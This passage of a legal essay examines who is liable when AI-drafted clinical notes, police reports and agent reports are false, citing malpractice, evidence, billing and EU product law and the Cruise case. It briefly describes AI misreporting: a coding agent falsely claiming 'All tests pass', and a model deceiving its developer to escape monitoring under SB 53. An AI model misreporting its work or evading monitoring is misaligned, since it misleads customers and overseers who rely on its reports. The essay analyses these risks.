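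The store would have little trouble using the first three. It can offer the agent's report to show what the company told its customer, which does not require the report to be true. It can then offer the log to show that the report was wrong. A hash chain would help to authenticate the log.

The company is in a weaker position if it relies on the agent's report to prove that the tests ran. The hearsay rule might not keep the report out, even though Yang and colleagues found that such reports often contain unfaithful claims. The business-records exception is meant to separate reliable routine records from unreliable ones, but a court considers it only if the text is hearsay. Rule 707 might not apply either, because whether the agent ran a command is an ordinary fact, not an expert conclusion. The judge could still exclude the report if its risk of misleading substantially outweighed its value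 as evidence, and the store's lawyer would ask why the company had not produced the test results from the log.

In a criminal case the gaps could be more serious. Suppose prosecutors charge an employee with destroying files, and the log lists a deletion by an AI agent under the employee's account. A technician may certify that the log is an authentic copy. But under *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), which treated laboratory certificates as testimonial, the technician could not add a written opinion that the employee was responsible without coming to court to defend it. If the log had recorded the deletion under the agent's own identity, prosecutors might not have charged the employee.

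## Who is liable when the record is wrong

A court can admit or exclude a wrong record without deciding who should pay for the harm it caused. Who should pay depends mostly on older law about negligence, fraud, civil rights and defective products. Few of these rules mention AI, and many American ones vary by state. An important difference between them is how much a person must have known to be liable.

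### The person who signed

Crimes of false reporting usually require that the person knew the report was false. In California, a police officer commits a crime by filing a false report only if the officer intentionally makes a material statement that the officer knows is false. A doctor there commits a crime by creating a false medical record only if the doctor acts with fraudulent intent. The main federal offense of falsifying records requires that the person knew of the falsehood and meant to obstruct an investigation or other official matter.

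If the software writes "He agreed to a search" and the officer signs the report without reading it, the officer probably did not commit any of these crimes, however careless he was, because he did not know the sentence was there.

That defense has limits, because courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. An officer who skips the paragraph about consent because they suspect it is wrong could be convicted, while one who simply trusts the software probably could not. The attestation creates a separate risk, because someone who signs "I have reviewed this report" without opening it knows that this sentence is false, whatever they knew about the rest. A prosecutor would still have to show that the false statement about the review was material.

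| Route against the signer | State of mind required | Does an unread AI error qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Crime of false reporting | Knowledge, often with intent to mislead | Usually not |
| Civil claim for fabricated evidence | Deliberate fabrication; recklessness in some claims | Seldom |
| Malpractice | Lack of reasonable care | Yes, if it harmed the patient |
| Professional discipline | Varies; carelessness can be enough | Often |

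Unutzer's *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* applies the four elements of a malpractice claim to AI scribes. The doctor must have owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, the breach must have caused an injury, and the injury must be one the law compensates. Courts have held that the duty includes preparing competent records. It is no defense that software wrote the note, because Medicare's signature rule identifies the responsible clinician either way. The doctor has a better chance of disputing causation, for example by showing that the next doctor never read the note or would have given the same treatment without it.

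Unutzer considers the risk low in any one case because the software has to make a serious error, the doctor has to miss it, and the error has to harm the patient. The risk adds up over thousands of visits. Healthcare Dive reported in September 2026 that no malpractice cases tied to AI scribes were public. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, warned in the article that this "doesn't mean there are zero," since such suits take a long time.

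Evidence about the tools also affects what counts as reasonable care. Healthcare Dive describes a 2026 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which graders compared notes from 11 commercial AI scribes with notes by 18 clinicians. The AI scribes scored lower in all ten areas of quality. After results like these, a doctor who signs notes without reading them will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected an error.

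A doctor can be disciplined for a bad record even if no patient was hurt. In California, failing to keep adequate and accurate records is unprofessional conduct, which the medical board can act on. The doctor would probably argue that the error was isolated and that they corrected it promptly. A police department can discipline an officer for a careless report. Prosecutors must also tell the defense about officers whose honesty is in doubt, so they keep lists of them, and being listed can end an officer's career. An officer would argue that missing a software error was careless, not dishonest.

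Someone jailed because of a false police report can sue the officer in federal court for violating their constitutional rights. They generally have to prove that the officer deliberately fabricated evidence and that its use deprived them of their liberty. The Supreme Court held in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986) that negligence does not violate the right to due process. Recklessness can be enough when the false statement was in a warrant application. Officers also have *qualified immunity*, which protects them unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established.

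These rules treat the driver in the invented traffic stop worse than a surgical patient. A patient injured because a surgeon carelessly signed a false sentence has a claim, but a driver jailed because an officer did the same may have none, since nobody fabricated anything on purpose.

### The hospital or police department

A hospital is ordinarily liable for its employees' negligence, but many surgeons are independent contractors, not employees. The hospital can also be negligent itself in choosing or running the software. Medical Economics (2025) lists testing, staff training, consent procedures and auditing among the hospital's duties. The patient has to prove that the hospital failed in one of these duties and that the failure contributed to the harm.

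The strongest evidence against a hospital would be proof that it already knew its AI scribe made errors. OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026) summarizes reports by Kaiser Permanente clinicians in Oakland, California, that their scribe often produced inaccurate notes. If a hospital receives such complaints and changes nothing, a patient harmed by the same kind of error has a much better case.

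A hospital usually can't defend itself by pointing to a regulator's approval of its AI scribe. Gerke and colleagues (2025), in *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence*, explain that US law did not treat the scribes then on sale as medical devices, which left others to make sure they were safe. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, none of the 27 scribes in use in England's health service is regulated as a medical device either.

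The hospital will probably reply that it ran a pilot, trained its staff and required them to review every draft. That is a good defense if staff had time for the reviews. A hospital that fills the time saved with more appointments weakens its case, particularly since tests with planted errors suggest that even doctors who read the drafts miss most mistakes.

Suing a city over its police is harder, because federal civil-rights law does not make a city automatically liable for what an officer does. The driver has to show that the city's own policy or custom caused a constitutional violation, or that its training was so poor that it amounted to deliberate indifference. A department that had turned off its software's safeguards despite known errors would be vulnerable to such a claim. But the driver must usually prove an underlying violation, so the city, too, may avoid liability because nobody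 knew the sentence was false. State law sometimes allows an ordinary negligence claim, but it often gives cities and officers immunities.

Billing law is much stricter about unread drafts. If a hospital bills Medicare for care that a note records but the hospital didn't give, the federal False Claims Act may apply. The hospital must have acted knowingly, but that includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. The hospital can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, set at over $14,000 in 2025. Overbilling a thousand visits by $40 each would cost Medicare $40,000, but the penalties could in principle exceed $14 million.

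The falsehood also has to matter to the payment. Since 2021, Medicare has set the price of office visits by the complexity of the decisions or the time spent, so an invented physical examination would not ordinarily raise the bill, but an invented procedure or an extra 20 minutes could. The hospital's best defense is that it made an honest mistake, found it and repaid the money. Medicare's rules generally give it 60 days to return an overpayment after identifying it, with extra time to investigate. A hospital that avoids audits of its notes so it won't find overpayments takes a risk, because ignoring obvious signs of a problem can itself be reckless.

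### The company that made the software

Vendors can use their contracts to pass risk to the customer. A contract may require a clinician to check every draft, limit what the vendor pays for errors, or have the hospital cover claims against the vendor. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes that these terms are confidential and differ between customers, so nobody can say how common each one is. The patient never signed the contract, so it doesn't prevent them from suing the vendor, and it mainly determines whether the vendor or the customer pays in the end.

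In an American product-liability suit, the patient has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The vendor can argue that software is a service, not a product, and that a trained professional was supposed to catch the error. Courts have disagreed on the first argument. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law on how to divide responsibility when a patient blames an AI tool.

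The European Union's new product-liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The law firm Morais Leitão says it also covers software that customers use through the cloud. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later update or modification is substantial enough to bring them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

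The injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this caused the damage. Several rules help them do so:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely.
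- A contract cannot limit what the maker owes the injured person.
- Someone else's mistake does not reduce the maker's liability to that person.

The last rule undermines the vendor's usual defense, that a doctor should have noticed the error. If a defective AI scribe omits an allergy, the vendor cannot use the doctor's oversight to reduce what it owes the patient, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

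The disclosure rule covers evidence that the maker has. If its software deleted the first draft, the maker may have nothing to disclose and may face no presumption for failing to disclose it. The claimant would then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

The vendor can also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though language models are well known to invent text. Or it may argue that the complaint is about wrong information, since the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not defective even though it wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A false clinical note differs because the software was sold to produce accurate notes, but no court has yet applied the new directive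 to such a note.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for damage to data they never use for work. Detention itself is not covered, so a driver wrongly detained because of an AI-drafted report could claim only if the detention caused a listed harm, such as a diagnosed psychological illness. A company whose records an AI agent corrupted could not claim.

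### Pieces and the first accuracy disputes

A vendor can also be liable for its advertising. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarized patients' records and drafted clinical notes, and at least four Texas hospitals received it. According to Troutman Pepper (2024), the company's website claimed a "severe hallucination" rate below 0.001%. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might violate the state's law against deceptive trade practices, and his office announced a settlement on September 18, 2024.

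Pieces agreed to explain clearly in its advertising what its accuracy figures meant or, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes, to have an independent auditor support them. The agreement lasts five years, though the company can ask the attorney general to end it after one. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its rate accurately, but no court ruled on the question.

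The claimed rate of severe errors, below one in 100,000, would have been very hard to demonstrate. A tester who found no severe errors would still need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. If the company counted sentences instead of summaries, the same figure would allow many more faulty summaries. A hospital that relied on a false figure might have its own claim for misrepresentation, unless its contract excluded statements made in advertising.

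Few suits against users of AI scribes concern accuracy. One that partly does is a proposed class action filed against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in November 2025. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, the main complaint is that a clinic recorded a July appointment without the patient's consent, which he discovered when he read his notes. He also alleges, according to Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, that the scribe, made by Abridge, automatically added statements to patients' charts falsely saying they had been told about the recording and had consented. If he proves this, the statements could have come from a template that added them to every note, and such an error is easier to trace to the product than a single misheard word.

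A 2026 ruling in Washington State that patients have no right to ambient AI recordings could make errors in their records harder for them to find. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that the judge compared exam-room audio to a doctor's handwritten notes and found that it was for administrative purposes. The ruling did not address the accuracy of a note. A patient who sues for malpractice may still get the audio through discovery, but has to decide whether to sue before hearing it.

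### The company that uses an AI agent

An AI agent cannot own money or be sued, so the company that uses it is responsible for what it reports. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

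The online store whose orders a coding agent corrupted after reporting "All tests pass" could bring the same kind of claim. The store would have to show that the statement was false, that the software company failed to take reasonable care to make it accurate, and that the store lost money by reasonably relying on it. Fraud would be harder to prove because the store would generally have to show that someone at the company knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

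The company's best defense is probably its contract. American courts often limit businesses to contract claims for purely financial losses, and the contract may cap the amount or exclude lost sales. The company could also argue that the store should have tested the change before using it. But since January 2026, California has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

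### A crash report that left out the dragging

In the Cruise case, people left a material event out of an official report. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car did not detect that she was underneath it. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

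Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees summarized the crash on a video call the following morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon the company submitted a written report that also left out the dragging, although it was supposed to cover events before, during and after the crash.

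The same day, Cruise gave NHTSA the complete video, which contradicted the official report. But Cruise did not correct the report, and a second report ten days after the crash didn't correct it either.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November, Cruise admitted to submitting a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, a safety compliance program and three years of supervision, during which prosecutors could revive the charge if it broke the agreement. California had already suspended Cruise's license to operate driverless cars. Fortune (2024) reported that the company lost many of its leaders and about a quarter of its staff. Some of that damage came from the crash itself rather than the report's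 omission.

An AI system that drafted the report from the car's own detection data could have left out the same crucial fact while staying faithful to its source, because that data would not have shown a person under the car. Cruise would then have had a better defense to the criminal charge, but only until someone who had seen the video read the report. Leaving an error in place after discovering it is much stronger evidence of intent than failing to notice it. Throughout, Cruise would still have had a civil duty to file a complete report.

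### Reporting AI incidents

The EU and California also require some companies to report serious incidents that involve AI. Latham & Watkins explains that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to notify the national authority of serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, even if the system caused them indirectly. The general deadline is 15 days after the company learns of the incident, but it is ten days if someone has died and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company can meet the deadline with an incomplete report and complete it later.

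The European Commission expected this duty to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until then, a provider can argue that its system does not yet count as high-risk and that it has nothing to report. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

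California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest AI models since January 2026. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this causes injury or death. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI scribe's omission of a complication from a medical note would not qualify.

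Under both laws, the company with the duty to report remains responsible for the content, even if AI drafted it. In California, large developers can face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that sent an AI draft without checking it might show good faith, but would struggle to show that doing so was reasonable.

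An incident report about an AI agent's failure carries an extra risk because the agent, or another copy of the same model, may draft it, and the regulator would then receive a self-report. The company should have someone compare the draft with the action log before sending it to the regulator.

### An operative note that omits a complication

Suppose a surgeon nicks a patient's bowel, says so aloud and closes the hole with two stitches. An AI system drafts the note from the operating-room audio, but leaves out the repair and adds "no complications." The surgeon signs the note without reading it. Twelve other surgeons have already told the hospital that the software leaves out repairs, but the hospital has not acted. The vendor has seen the same fault in its own tests but has not warned its customers.

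That night the patient develops a fever. The ward doctor reads the note and treats a suspected chest infection, which delays the surgeons' discovery of the leaking bowel by 14 hours. The patient's total loss is $1 million, but $400,000 of it would have occurred even with prompt treatment.

The note did not cause that $400,000. The patient could recover it only by proving that the nick or the repair was itself careless, and careful surgeons sometimes nick a bowel too. The other $600,000 came from the delay. Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the responsibility to the surgeon for signing an unread note, 30% to the hospital for ignoring the complaints and 20% to the vendor for the known fault. The final cost also depends on contracts and employment:

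| Party | Jury's division | If the hospital agreed to cover claims against the vendor | If the hospital also employs the surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Hospital | $180,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Vendor | $120,000 | $0 | $0 |

The percentages are invented, and another jury could reasonably choose different ones. It might also blame the ward doctor. Some states would let the patient collect the whole $600,000 from any one defendant, who would then have to pursue the others for their shares. Under the EU directive, a patient could claim the full loss from the vendor if the software was defective.

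Small changes in the facts can also change who owes what. If the first draft mentioned the repair and the surgeon deleted it to avoid a lawsuit, the surgeon has falsified the record and may have committed a crime, and insurance might not cover liability for the deletion. If the ward doctor would have suspected a chest infection even with the repair on record, the omission caused no loss and nobody owes anything for it. If the hospital kept no first draft or recording, the surgeon may be unable to show that the software left out the repair, so the vendor could owe nothing.

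### Who should bear the loss

The simplest proposal is to hold the signer liable for errors. This gives signers a reason to read drafts and correct mistakes that only they could recognize. But signers don't control the model, the template or how much time they have for review. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, warn that the person nearest to a system can end up taking the blame for its failures. If that person reliably pays, the vendor and the hospital have less reason to prevent the errors.

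Another proposal, described in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, divides responsibility by how independently the software works. The developer would be responsible for a tool that works on its own, and the clinician for one that only assists. This seems fair, but it gives vendors a reason to call every product an assistant and add a signature box, even if they know that users rarely change the draft.

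The EU's approach gives the maker a strong reason to fix errors that recur across thousands of records and that no single doctor could fix. It would probably raise prices, and vendors might ban risky uses of their products. Users might also become less careful, though they could still be sued for negligence. The cardiovascular review favors strict liability shared among several parties. This would make compensation easier to get, but each party might leave it to the others to prevent errors. A no-fault fund could pay even faster, but it would do little to improve the software unless contributions rose with each product's error rate.

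The most practical arrangement may be for the hospital to pay the patient first, then recover money from the vendor when the evidence shows a product fault. The hospital chooses the software, decides how much time doctors have to review drafts, and can keep the recording and first draft it would need to prove its claim. It would also have a reason to reject contracts that prevent it from recovering the money. Small practices would need insurance, since one serious claim could ruin them.

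Making police departments liable for their software's errors would require new legislation, because immunity and the knowledge requirement often leave nobody to pay. A state could require a department to compensate anyone it detained because of a false statement that its software introduced into a report, whether or not an officer knew the statement was false. The department would then have a financial reason to check statements about consent, threats and weapons against the footage before making an arrest report final.
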